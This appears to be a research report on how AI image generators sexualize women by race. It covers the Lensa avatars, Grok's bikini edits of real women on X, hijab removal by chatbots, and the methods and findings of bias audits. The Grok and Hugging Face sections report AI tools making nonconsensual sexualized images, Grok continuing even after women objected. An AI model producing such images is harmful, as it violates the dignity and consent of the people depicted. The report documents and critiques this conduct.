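These accounts show that Lensa sexualized women who hadn't asked for it. Several people found this independently, some of them using photos chosen to make sexualized results unlikely. The accounts are also the best evidence of how it feels to be depicted this way, which can't be learned from counting images.

These accounts don't give a rate, and they are weak evidence of a racial gap. Heikkilä's 100 avatars, 30 of them sexualized, all came from one copy of the model, trained on her selfies. If her white colleague also had 100 avatars, two of them nude, random starting noise would be unlikely to explain the difference between 16 nude avatars and two, but something in the selfies other than race still could. A comparison between races has only three observations here, because each woman counts as one.

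The results also varied a lot among women with Asian heritage. Heikkilä got 16 topless avatars, Clark got none, and Mercado mentioned none. Clark and Mercado are half white, which may be part of the reason, but there are too few people here to tell.

Complaints are also a poor measure of how common the problem was. People who got nude avatars had more reason to speak up than those who got pleasant ones and mostly just posted them. With millions of users, even a rare fault would produce thousands of complaints. The 135 articles can't be counted as separate tests either. Miltner found that the critical coverage drew mainly on a few articles in TechCrunch, Wired and MIT Technology Review, which other outlets linked to and summarized.

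If the previous section's reasoning about captions is right, race should have a weaker effect with selfies than with a written racial label. Heikkilä's results seem too strong to fit that prediction, but it's impossible to tell without the prompts. Prisma Labs could have settled much of this by running the same prompts on photos of a few hundred women and counting the sexualized images.

### Hijabs and headshot tools

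Digital Camera World's *We need to address AI's obsession with boobs* reports sexualized results from Midjourney and Photo AI as well as Lensa, even for innocent requests. It is another first-person account that does not compare results by race.

*AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), an opinion piece in Dawn by a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a more systematic test, which involved uploading photos of women in hijab to 25 paid image and headshot tools. Twenty-two of them replaced the hijab with generated hair. The other three were inconsistent and sometimes left a distorted or partial covering.

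Removing a woman's hijab from a headshot doesn't count as sexualization in the sense used here, because an NSFW detector wouldn't normally classify hair as sexual. But many women wear the hijab for modesty, and a woman whose headshot omits it without her asking may object for much the same reason as a Lensa user who gets a topless image. The likely cause is also similar. A model trained on far more professional portraits of women with uncovered hair than with covered hair may default to showing hair. Running the same tools on photos of people in turbans or winter hats would help show whether the hijab is a special case.

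### Why requests for sexual pictures measure demand

Many of the largest counts come from a different situation, where users ask for a sexual picture, usually of another person without her consent. These counts are often cited in the same discussion, but they measure what users want.

If most users of an undressing tool upload photos of Korean singers, most of its output will show naked Korean women, even if the tool works the same way on photos of people of any race. To find out whether the tool itself treats races differently, a researcher would have to make the same request for women of different races and compare how sexual the results are, or how often the tool refuses.

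The Korean example is close to reality. In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), the company Deeptrace reported that South Korean pop singers made up about a quarter of the people shown on the deepfake pornography sites it examined. Deepfakes are realistic fake videos or images of real people, then mostly made by swapping one face for another. In 2023, the company Security Hero put the share of South Korean singers and actresses at 53%.

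Both companies recorded nationality and occupation, not race. They also collected their figures from different sets of sites, so the two figures can't be used to show that the share doubled in four years. Racial fetishization may be one reason for the high shares. Another is that Korean pop stars have huge international followings and appear in an enormous amount of high-quality video, which made face-swapping easier.

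Counts based on celebrities also miss many targets. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made nudes on the forum 4chan, found that about 56% of the images and videos showed people who weren't celebrities. The method behind the Korean figures wouldn't work for unknown women, because nobody can look up their nationality from a photo.

### Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photos with requests to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, such as "put her in a bikini". Grok posted the altered pictures in the same thread. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million, or 41%, were sexualized images of women. The newspaper published no breakdown by race.

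For *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the European research group AI Forensics collected 20,000 of Grok's images from December 25 to January 1 and had another AI model classify them. In 53% of the images, someone was wearing minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. The classifier recorded apparent gender, apparent age, clothing and whether the person was a public figure, but not race.

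The evidence about particular groups comes from individual cases. Rai (2026), in *Grok's AI tool stripping women on X opens up a new frontier*, interviewed women in India. Ruchi Kokcha, an author in Delhi, had posted a New Year selfie, and anonymous accounts had Grok edit it to show her in a bikini and then a "micro bikini". Grok kept altering Kokcha's picture even after women began posting messages telling it that they didn't consent. Ruchika Sharma, a historian, was used to abusive comments, but said that with Grok she had "absolutely no control and no agency".

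Wired reported in January 2026 that people were using Grok to undress women pictured in hijabs and saris. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, condemned the use of Grok to "unveil" and sexualize Muslim women, but gave no numbers. One prominent target was Rama Duwaji, whose husband, Zohran Mamdani, had just become New York's first Muslim mayor. She wore a coat by a Palestinian-Lebanese designer to the swearing-in. According to Lorenz (2026) in *Grok Is Undressing Women and Children. Only Elon Musk Is to Blame*, men used Grok within hours to replace the coat with bikinis, one of them covered in swastikas.

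Some of these requests were clearly about religion or ethnicity, since they focused on the garment. But they don't show that women of color were targeted more than white women. The Quint, an Indian news site, concluded that the trend "did not discriminate" and affected people across the world. That is also an impression, and a fair test would require knowing how many photos women of each group had posted. India is X's third-largest market, so one would expect many Indian victims even if users had picked women at random.

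In many cases, hostility may explain the choice of target better than attraction does. Williams (2026) had earlier studied more than two dozen "undressing apps", and *Grok Supercharges the Nonconsensual Pornography Epidemic* reports that many advertised themselves as a private way to explore sexual fantasies. On X, by contrast, people used Grok openly against women they seemed to dislike, and the swastikas in Duwaji's case are consistent with this.

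In mid-January, xAI announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, according to DW. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's pictures on X with people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by January 13 and 14. So many users are unlikely to have lost interest within two weeks. Such counts depend on what the company permits as well as on what people ask for, so they are imperfect even as measures of demand. Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures.

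On October 1, 2026, the Guardian published a test of whether chatbots would remove a hijab from a picture of an AI-generated woman. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok both removed the hijab but refused to remove a woman's dress. Google's Gemini at first declined to remove the hijab, then showed the woman with uncovered hair when asked to make her look more "western".

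ChatGPT's stated reason was that removing a dress exposes the body, while removing a hijab only changes a head covering. It also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit, so the rule wasn't specific to Muslims. But a rule based only on bare skin gives less protection to women who also consider uncovered hair to be exposure. The Guardian varied the garment but not the woman's race, so its test can't show whether the chatbots would refuse to undress a white woman more often than an Asian woman.

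### The Hugging Face study

The cleanest measurement of demand comes from *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). The researchers set up image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and recorded what people asked for. Spaces are free demonstrations that anyone can use in a browser. The researchers' Spaces weren't advertised as sexual, and every user got an error message instead of a picture.

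In one week, the researchers collected 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified 73% of them as sexual, and the researchers checked some of its classifications by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women, or roughly 620 requests. The 95% covers all of these ways of sexualizing someone, though it is sometimes described as a share of "undressing requests".

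Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognizable person. Bouchaud and Semenzin couldn't tell how many of the people in the other requests were real rather than AI-generated. To protect privacy, they recorded nothing that would identify users, so it is also unclear how many people sent the 1,081 requests. A few users could have sent a large share of them.

The study reports no figures on race, though some requests mentioned ethnicity or religion. One example asks for women in hijab to be undressed with their headscarves left on, which suggests that the hijab was part of the appeal for this user. A single example can't show how common such requests are.

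In a separate test, Bouchaud and Semenzin tried nine of the models behind popular image-editing Spaces. They uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person and asked each model to show the person topless, with the same pose and face. Seven complied. Repeating the request with otherwise similar pictures of women of different races would test whether the models treat them differently when a user asks for nudity.

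## How to measure sexualization by race and gender together

Audits that examine race and gender together mostly follow *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photo. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the programs were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women more than 30% of the time. An average over everyone would have hidden most of that failure.

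To measure sexualization by race and gender together, an auditor writes prompts that differ only in race and gender, generates many pictures for each group, scores every picture the same way, and compares the groups. A poor choice at any step can create a false difference between groups, hide a real one, or change its apparent size.

### Wording the prompts

The smallest useful audit has four prompts, for an Asian woman, an Asian man, a white woman and a white man. Including men shows whether the word "Asian" makes pictures of both men and women more sexual or mainly those of women. Most audits use more prompts. *Bias at the End of the Score*, by Magid and colleagues, uses 420, combining race and gender labels with 35 everyday contexts. Varying the context guards against a result that depends on one odd prompt and can show whether a gap appears in pictures set at a dining table or only in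 those set on a beach.

The prompts "an Asian woman" and "a woman from Japan" test different associations, so a generator could show a large gap on one and none on the other. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about Asian women in general should use both forms, vary the country in the second, and report the results for each form separately.

The comparison prompt also needs care, because captions probably mention that a person is white less often than that a person is Asian, so "a white woman" may be a slightly unusual phrase in a generator's training data. Magid and colleagues include prompts that give a gender but no race. These provide a second baseline, although the resulting pictures show whichever races the generator draws by default.

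Auditors can also prompt with a proxy, a detail that suggests a race without naming it, as a surname often does. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares three generators using proxies and examines the results by type of proxy and by individual prompt. Prompts with proxies are closer to the requests people ordinarily write. But the generator may not draw the race the auditor intended, so someone must classify the people in the pictures, which adds another source of error.

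The other words in the prompt should be neutral. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) studied adjectives such as "intelligent" and "unhappy", but it also included 200 pictures per race-gender group generated with no adjective. That set is the most useful for measuring unrequested sexualization. The noun might matter too, since a generator may not treat "woman", which Ghosh and Caliskan used, the same as "female", which Magid and colleagues used.

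### Headshots and full bodies

Ghosh and Caliskan's request for "a front-facing photo" didn't specify how much of the body to show, and the images were headshots for some countries and fuller views for others. This framing probably explains part of the gap in the countries' scores, because a headshot contains little for a detector to flag. That doesn't make the audit flawed, because showing one woman's face and another woman's hips in response to the same request is part of the sexualization.

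Magid and colleagues' prompts specify a "full body photo", which should remove much of the difference in framing. They test only whether the generator dresses and poses women differently when it has to show their whole bodies. Running both kinds of prompt takes little effort, and if a gap appears when the prompt leaves framing open but vanishes when it specifies a full-body photo, framing was the likely cause.

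Cropping images can also remove evidence of sexualization. Doh and colleagues cropped their pictures to the face for their main analysis, which was about attractiveness, but ran their NSFW detector on the uncropped originals.

### Pictures that the filter blanks

A safety filter removes the pictures that matter most to the audit. It replaced 17 of Ghosh and Caliskan's 150 pictures for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru with black squares. If a detector flagged 60 of the other 133 as sexualized (an invented figure), leaving out the blanks would give a rate of 45%. Counting the blanks as sexualized would give 51%, and running the detector on them would give 40% if it labeled them neutral.

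The best solution is to switch the filter off, which auditors can do with open models they run themselves. With a commercial product, they can only count the blanks and refusals for each group and report the range.

A picture that the safety filter blanks out isn't necessarily sexualized. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) had Stable Diffusion generate pictures from the captions of ordinary web photos. Women accounted for 35% of the original photos, but 52% of the generated pictures that the filter labeled unsafe came from captions of photos of women. Some of those pictures may have been sexual, but the filter also makes mistakes, and may make more of them for some groups.

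### What an NSFW detector scores

Several studies use versions of the same free detector. Its documentation, GantMan's *NSFW Detection Machine Learning Model*, lists five classes: drawings, hentai (pornographic drawings), neutral, porn, and "sexy", which means sexually explicit but not pornographic. The detector scores each picture on every class, and the scores add up to 1.

Researchers turn these scores into a result in different ways. Ghosh and Caliskan count a picture as NSFW if "sexy" scores higher than "neutral". Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, require a "porn" score above 0.7. Birhane and Prabhu (2020), in *Large image datasets*, add up "hentai", "porn" and "sexy" and report the average. Two invented pictures show how much this matters:

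| | Suggestive picture | Pornographic picture |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Hentai | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Neutral | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Porn | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Sexy | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| "Sexy" above "neutral" | NSFW | not NSFW |
| "Porn" above 0.7 | not NSFW | NSFW |
| Sum of three classes | 0.63 | 0.89 |

The first rule misses outright pornography, and the second misses nearly all the non-nude content that users of avatar apps complained about. Rates from studies with different rules are therefore not comparable, even when the studies use the same detector. For ordinary portrait prompts, the sum of the three classes is probably the best of these options.

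Ghosh and Caliskan's published averages for Colombian women are 0.73 for "sexy" and 0.51 for "neutral". These total 1.24, but the averages for any two classes can't total more than 1. The totals are too high for nine of the 11 countries in their main table, and rounding could explain only one of these. Ghosh and Caliskan say they averaged 2,500 values per prompt, but 50 pictures would give only 50 scores for each class. The order of the countries may still be right, particularly since Ghosh and Caliskan also looked through the pictures. But a score of 0.73 doesn't mean that 73% of the pictures were sexualized, and it may not be an average probability either.

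*Bias at the End of the Score* uses a newer detector that sorts pictures into four levels: neutral, low, medium and high. Magid and colleagues count everything except neutral as NSFW. This catches mild cases but counts a low neckline the same as full nudity, so a group with more explicit pictures could have the same NSFW rate as a group with milder ones.

### What detectors respond to

Detectors trained on labeled pictures learn something slightly different from sexualization. The journalist Gianluca Mauro tested Microsoft's detector on himself for the Guardian's *'There Is No Standard'* (2023). He scored below 22% for "raciness" when bare-chested in long pants, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when someone held the bra next to him. The detector seems to have been reacting to the bra, regardless of who wore it.

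Leu and colleagues measured such errors more systematically. They ran three detectors on thousands of web photos that they treated as safe, so every flag counted as a false positive. The rates were:

| Detector | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-class detector | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 5.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 1.6% |

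All three made more errors on women, and the first two did so by a wide margin. Maps of which pixels mattered showed that the detectors often relied on women's faces. Stable Diffusion's filter also flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts. This is awkward for anyone who runs that filter on Magid and colleagues' contexts, which include eating a banana and eating a hot dog. (They used another detector.)

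The results by skin tone favor the claim that generators sexualize women of color more, because if detectors over-flag lighter skin, they would tend to understate a gap between darker-skinned and white women. But the audit had about eight times as many photos of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people, and Leu and colleagues tested gender and skin tone separately. They give no figure for darker-skinned women, so their audit could miss the kind of combined disparity that *Gender Shades* found in face analysis. The "lighter" and "darker" categories also provide no specific information about East Asian women.

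They also measured only false positives, because no properly labeled collection of sexual pictures was available. Their study therefore can't show whether the share of sexualized pictures that each detector misses also differs by race.

Detectors also disagree about paintings. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), three detectors had different error rates on the same artworks, and two of them flagged female figures significantly more often than male ones. Running two detectors is therefore an easy check. If a gap appears with only one of them, detector error is the first explanation to test.

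None of the detector's five classes covers submission, so it may well classify a clothed woman kneeling with lowered eyes as neutral. An audit that uses only a detector could therefore miss the stereotype of East Asian women as passive.

### The share of the body that is bare skin

Magid and colleagues also measure skin exposure. A program labels each pixel of the person as body skin, face skin, clothing or hair. The score is then:

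skin exposure = body skin ÷ (body skin + face skin + clothing + hair)

If a person takes up 100,000 pixels and 20,000 of them are body skin, the score is 20,000 / 100,000, or 0.20. Face skin counts only in the denominator, because otherwise a non-sexualized portrait, which is mostly face, would get a high score.

This measure has three advantages over a detector. Anyone can see what it counts, it can register a change from long sleeves to a strapless top that a yes-or-no detector would miss, and it doesn't rely on a built-in judgment that a bra is sexual.

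But the measure counts all bare skin equally. A shirtless man on a skateboard could outscore a woman in lingerie whose long hair and stockings cover some of her skin. A sari raises the score because it bares the midriff, and a hijab lowers it slightly because it covers the neck. A tight dress counts as clothing however much it emphasizes the body, and the kneeling woman scores close to zero. The measure also depends on the program telling skin from cloth equally well for every skin tone, which an auditor should check by hand, especially with beige and brown clothes. Magid and colleagues say that bare skin is not inherently a problem and that they are concerned with differences between groups.

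### Human coders

Human raters can judge pose, gaze and camera angle, and they can recognize ordinary dress. Their main drawback is cost. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) examines whether generators make Black girls look older than white girls. The researchers recruited 192 American raters, balanced by race and gender, and collected six ratings per picture. The raters scored each outfit from 1 to 5 for tightness, neckline, coverage and how revealing it was overall. To save money, the researchers left out Asian and Latina girls.

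Castleman and Korolova first tried two automatic methods, CLIP scores and a language model acting as judge, and found that neither described the pictures accurately. Newer models may well be more accurate, but an auditor would have to show this for every group.

All four of those questions concern clothing, so even careful raters would give the kneeling woman a low score. An audit of stereotypes about East Asian women needs separate questions about posture and about whether the person seems passive or sexually available.

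Raters can also share the bias they are supposed to measure. If they tend to see an Asian woman as more sexual than a white woman in the same dress and pose, their ratings will show a gap that isn't in the pictures. High agreement among raters doesn't rule this out, because they may all hold the same stereotype. Castleman and Korolova acknowledged the problem and tried to reduce it by describing each point on the scale. Specific questions, such as whether the neckline shows cleavage, are less open to this bias than "How sexual is this picture?"

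The choice of raters can affect the results. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* had three people rate each of 1,200 pictures and recruited only women and nonbinary people who often used visual social media. That suits a study of beauty standards, but these raters' sense of what is sexual may differ from that of men or older people. Abeba Birhane, an expert on image datasets, told the Guardian that there can't be "one single uncontested definition of raciness". An audit can use a contested definition as long as it applies the same one to every group.

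### How a biased detector creates a gap

A detector's errors matter most when they differ between the groups. The rate that it reports is:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose that 10% of the pictures in each of two groups are sexualized, and that the detector's sensitivity, the share of sexualized pictures it catches, is 90% for both. Suppose also that it wrongly flags 2% of the non-sexualized pictures in the first group and 10% in the second.

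In the first group, the classifier correctly flags 9% of all pictures and wrongly flags another 1.8%, for a measured rate of 10.8%. In the second, it correctly flags 9% and wrongly flags another 9%, for a measured rate of 18%. The audit would report a gap of 7.2 points even though the true rates are the same.

Overall accuracy does not reveal this. The detector in the example is right about 94% of the time across the two groups, close to the 93% in the five-class detector's documentation. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) similarly argues that two classifiers that sort generated pictures into groups can have almost the same average accuracy but give quite different errors, because the result depends on accuracy within each class.

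The same arithmetic can hide a real gap. If the true rates are 10% for white women and 20% for darker-skinned women, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of ordinary pictures of white women but only 2% of those of darker-skinned women, the measured rates are 18% and 19.6%, a gap of 1.6 points instead of ten.

Ghosh and Caliskan defend their detector by arguing that it understates the problem, since in earlier work it missed pictures that people had judged sexual. It probably does understate the overall level, but the comparison between groups could still be wrong. By their own account, the earlier work used only pictures of white people, so it couldn't show whether the detector is equally accurate across races.

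An auditor can fix much of this by having people code a random sample of pictures from every group. Comparing their answers with the detector's gives a sensitivity and a false-positive rate for each group, and then:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the second group in the first example, this gives (18 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or the correct 10%. The accuracy of the correction depends on the quality of the human coding and the size of the coded sample, but correcting is much better than assuming that the errors cancel out.

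### The intersectional gap

An intersectional gap is a difference of differences. The auditor finds how much more often the generator sexualizes Asian women than Asian men, does the same for white people, and subtracts the second figure from the first. In an invented audit, the rates are:

| | Men | Women | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5 |
| Asian | 5% | 25% | 20 points | 5 |

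Subtracting men's rate from women's gives a difference of 20 points in one group and 8 in the other, a gap of 12 points. Dividing women's rate by men's shows no gap, because the ratio is five in both groups. Both calculations are valid, but subtraction assumes that the effects of race and gender would add up if they didn't interact, while division assumes that they would multiply.

Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, compares odds and gives a third answer, which is a small gap. The odds ratio between women and men is about 6.3 for Asian people and 5.4 for white people. Magid and colleagues use ordinary linear regression with a race-times-gender term to analyze the scores that reward models give to pictures. If that method were applied to the rates in the table, the coefficient on the term would be the 12 points.

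A reported "intersectional gap" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also state whether they measured it in percentage points or as a ratio, preferably having chosen the scale before seeing the results. They should publish all four rates, and the number of pictures behind each, so that readers can do either calculation. Points are better for describing harm. Out of 1,000 portraits of each group, Asian women would get 150 more sexualized pictures than white women, while Asian men would get only 30 more than white men. Ratios may be more useful for finding the cause, since equal ratios would fit a generator in which race and gender each multiply the risk separately. If the rate for men is zero, the ratio can't be calculated and researchers have to use points.

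The main complaint compares Asian women with white women. Here the rates are 25% and 10%, a clear gap whether you subtract or divide. The intersectional gap measures whether race makes more difference for women than for men, so an audit could confirm the complaint without finding an intersectional gap.

Sexualization rates can be equal across groups and still be too high. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of audits, found that many define fairness as equality between groups without a good justification for that target. A generator that sexualized 25% of women in every racial group would pass such a test, which is another reason to publish each group's rate as well as the gap.

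### How many pictures are enough

Each picture starts from random noise, so every measured rate is uncertain. If 15 of 50 pictures are sexualized, the measured rate is 30% with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so the generator's true rate could be 20% or 40%.

Comparing two groups takes more pictures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 10% and 20%, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, an auditor needs about 200 pictures per group. With 50 per group, the chance is only about 30%, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be only weak evidence that the rates are equal. Telling 10% from 15% takes nearly 700 per group.

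The intersectional gap is even harder to estimate precisely because it combines the errors of four rates. In the invented audit above, 200 pictures per group would give a gap of 12 points with a margin of error of about eight points. With 50 per group, the margin would be about 16 points, so the audit could not rule out a gap of zero.

Ghosh and Caliskan's 50 pictures per prompt are enough to detect a very large difference, such as 15% versus 60%, but not to rank countries whose scores are close.

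Generating more pictures from the same prompt makes the measured rate of sexualization more precise only for that prompt. Two hundred pictures of a woman on a beach, for example, give a precise rate for beaches. Spreading them over many contexts gives a better estimate for ordinary use, as long as every group gets the same contexts in the same numbers.

Auditors can reduce the effect of chance by generating pictures of both groups from the same starting noise, which they control with a number called a seed. The paired pictures then differ less for reasons unrelated to the groups being compared. Ghosh and Caliskan chose random seeds because ordinary users get them, which is reasonable, but paired comparisons are also useful.

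Making many comparisons can also produce false positives. Twenty-seven countries make 351 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 18 of these would look significantly different even if the generator treated every country alike. Castleman and Korolova used a standard statistical correction for this. A simpler safeguard is to choose a few comparisons in advance, such as Japan with the UK, and retest any other striking difference with new pictures.

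## What audits of generated images found, group by group

The best-known figures on sexualization by nationality come from Ghosh and Caliskan's 2023 audit of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Stability AI released that version in December 2022 and has since replaced it several times, so the results describe an older model. They are still worth examining because later audits cover fewer groups or measure something other than sexualization.

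### The 2023 scores

The audit used 136 prompts. One was for "a front-facing photo of a person", and three others named a gender (man, woman or nonbinary). Another 24 covered six continents, using "person" and the three genders for each, and the last 108 did the same for 27 countries. Each prompt produced 50 pictures, for a total of 6,800. Ghosh and Caliskan didn't rerun any prompt to get a better set.

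They found the sexualization by accident. For women from Latin America, and from other countries such as Mexico and Egypt, the safety filter was blanking an average of seven to ten pictures out of 50. In an announcement from the University of Washington (2023), Ghosh said that even some of the pictures the filter let through were not safe for work. The two researchers then ran an NSFW detector on the pictures. These are the average scores they published for women:

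| Woman from | "Sexy" | "Neutral" | "Sexy" above "neutral"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 | Yes |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 | No |
| USA | 0.32 | 0.69 | No |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 | No |
| No country named | 0.26 | 0.72 | No |
| Australia | 0.23 | 0.71 | No |
| UK | 0.16 | 0.89 | No |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 | No |
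| Canada | 0.14 | not given | |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 | No |

Many of the pairs add up to more than 1, which is impossible, so the order of the countries is more meaningful than the exact values. Even the lowest score for women is about three times the men's average of 0.04.

The scores for majority-white countries range from 0.14 for Canada to 0.32 for the US, so any comparison with "white women" depends heavily on which country represents them.

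The British figure is also uncertain, because the paper's table and the university's announcement give 0.16 but the paper's text gives 0.11. Japanese and Ethiopian women score slightly below British women if the figure is 0.16 and slightly above if it is 0.11. Differences this small mean little with 50 pictures per country. Either way, the audit found no sign that Stable Diffusion 2.1 sexualized Japanese or Ethiopian women much more than British women.

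The audit published no scores for 15 of the 27 countries, including China, Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh, so its only Asian scores are for Japan and India. The missing Asian scores were probably fairly low, since in the announcement Ghosh contrasted the sexualized pictures with those of women from "other countries in Asia" as well as from the US and Canada.

### Latin American women

The evidence of sexualization is strongest for Latin American women. Venezuela, Colombia, Peru and Mexico are the only countries in the table with a higher average score for "sexy" than for "neutral". Mexico's "sexy" score is the lowest of the four, but it is almost twice that of the US and more than four times that of Canada. The audit wasn't designed to find these gaps, but they are too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

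The true scores were probably higher still, since the filter blanked 17 of the 150 pictures for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru. (That is fewer than six per prompt, which doesn't match the seven to ten that first caught the researchers' attention. Perhaps Mexico and Egypt had more.)

A sexualization score for Argentine women would have been especially informative, but Ghosh and Caliskan didn't publish one. Many Argentines are white, so a high score would suggest that the association is with the region more than with skin tone. Ghosh and Caliskan did measure how similar the pictures for each country were to those for "a woman from Latin America", and Argentina and Venezuela both scored 0.81 out of a possible 1. Given that similarity, Stable Diffusion probably sexualized Argentine women too. Similarity is only a loose guide, though, because Peru scored just 0.66 and still had a high "sexy" score.

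Later audits have mostly left out Latin American women. Doh and colleagues used the labels Asian, Black and white, and Castleman and Korolova generated pictures of only Black and white subjects. *Bias at the End of the Score* includes a Latino category but mainly examines how reward models affect a picture. There is therefore little evidence on whether the largest gap in the 2023 audit also appears in the default output of newer generators.

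### Indian and Egyptian women

Ghosh and Caliskan also conclude that Stable Diffusion sexualized Indian and Egyptian women, but their averages support this less well. The audit's rule for NSFW is a "sexy" score above the "neutral" score, and the averages for both countries fall far short of that. Egypt also scored below the US, and barely above the prompt for a woman that named no country.

Some pictures could count as NSFW even where the average did not. If 30% of the pictures of Indian women scored 0.90 for "sexy" and the rest scored 0.17, the average would be 0.39, as in the table, and that 30% would probably count as NSFW. If every picture scored close to 0.39, perhaps none would. Ghosh and Caliskan published only averages, not the share of pictures in each country that met their rule, which would have settled the question.

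The blanked pictures could also have changed Egypt's position. Suppose the filter blanked eight of the 50 Egyptian pictures, each of which would have scored 0.90, and the published average covers only the other 42. Including the eight would raise Egypt's average from 0.28 to 0.38, which is above the American score if the filter blanked no American pictures.

The case for Egypt therefore rests mainly on the black squares and on the researchers' observation that the pictures emphasized breasts and hips. That observation is evidence, since a detector can miss framing and pose. But the researchers gave no count, and some countries had already drawn their attention, so they may have looked harder at those.

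The evidence is stronger for India. Its score is more than twice the UK's, so Stable Diffusion 2.1 probably sexualized Indian women more than British women. The audit gives little evidence of a difference between Indian and American women, because India's score is only 0.07 above that of the US, and with 50 pictures per country, a gap that small could be chance.

Another problem is that the pictures for some countries were nearly all alike. Ghosh and Caliskan measured how much the pictures from a single prompt varied. The variance was 0.10 to 0.12 for "a person" from the US, the UK and four other majority-white countries, but below 0.01 for Egypt, Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Papua New Guinea. If the pictures of women were equally uniform, 50 pictures of an Egyptian woman were more like 50 versions of one picture. The score would then depend mostly on what that picture was, and a small change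 of wording, such as "an Egyptian woman", might change the score a lot.

### Black women

Ethiopia is the only sub-Saharan country with a published score, and that score, 0.14, is no evidence of a gap for Black women. The audit also generated pictures for Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa, but their scores weren't published. Of the five African countries, Ethiopia had the pictures most similar to those for "a woman from Africa", so that broader prompt may well have scored low too.

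Castleman and Korolova found more mixed results when they had people rate images from newer models. They tested Meta's image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Playground v2.5 and FLUX.1-dev in 2024 and 2025. For prompts about 18-year-olds, raters judged the clothes in Playground's pictures of Black women more revealing than those in its pictures of white women, by 0.77 points on a five-point scale. The differences were in the same direction for Meta (0.21 points), Stable Diffusion (0.12) and FLUX (0.07), but none of these three was statistically significant. With 60 pictures per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 0.2 points.

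Given the same prompts, Stable Diffusion and FLUX had the smallest racial gaps, but they showed women of both groups in more revealing clothes than Meta's model and Playground did.

These prompts asked for an "attractive", "beautiful" or "seductive" person in a dress, so some of the sexualization was requested, especially with "seductive", which invites a revealing dress. The published differences are averages over the three words, and they can't show whether Playground's gap would appear if a user asked for a Black woman in a dress without any of these adjectives.

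Black people are fairly rare in the pictures that models produce when users ask for sexual content without naming a race. In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) tested 30 sexual prompts on ten popular Stable Diffusion models, including versions that hobbyists had retrained, and generated 20 pictures per prompt with each model. They used a program to classify the race of the people shown. Overall, 41% of the sexual pictures showed white people and 8% showed Black people. For female nudity, the figures were 38% and 7%.

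Schneider and Hagendorff measured the racial makeup of the people in sexual pictures, while the complaint is about how often pictures of women of a given race are sexual. A model that rarely draws Black people will rarely draw them in sexual pictures, even if it sexualizes a large share of the Black women it does draw. To tell whether a model sexualizes Black women less often or just draws them less often, one would need to know how often it draws them in response to ordinary prompts. Schneider and Hagendorff's other prompts were about violence or public figures, so they don't provide that baseline.

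### What audits of newer and commercial generators measure

Many people now make pictures with commercial systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini, whose image models have little in common with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Researchers have recently audited some of these models, but mostly for biases other than sexualization.

For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Roberto Balestri generated 3,200 pictures with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using four neutral prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people in them appeared white. Google's model drew mostly women, while OpenAI's drew mostly men. The study measured gender, race and skin tone, but not clothing, pose or nudity.

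Running an NSFW detector on these pictures wouldn't have filled the gap, because they include too few women of color. If more than 96% of the 3,200 people appear white, fewer than 130 don't, and those include men and are split across two models and several racial groups. When a model generates so few people of color by default, an auditor has to name a race in the prompt to get enough pictures of women of color.

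*Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) compared women and men in 1,344 portraits made in March and April 2025 with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL. The women smiled more intensely than the men and tilted their heads more to the side, and their faces took up a smaller part of the visible figure. Earlier research links all three features to lower status. The study didn't compare races or measure sexualization.

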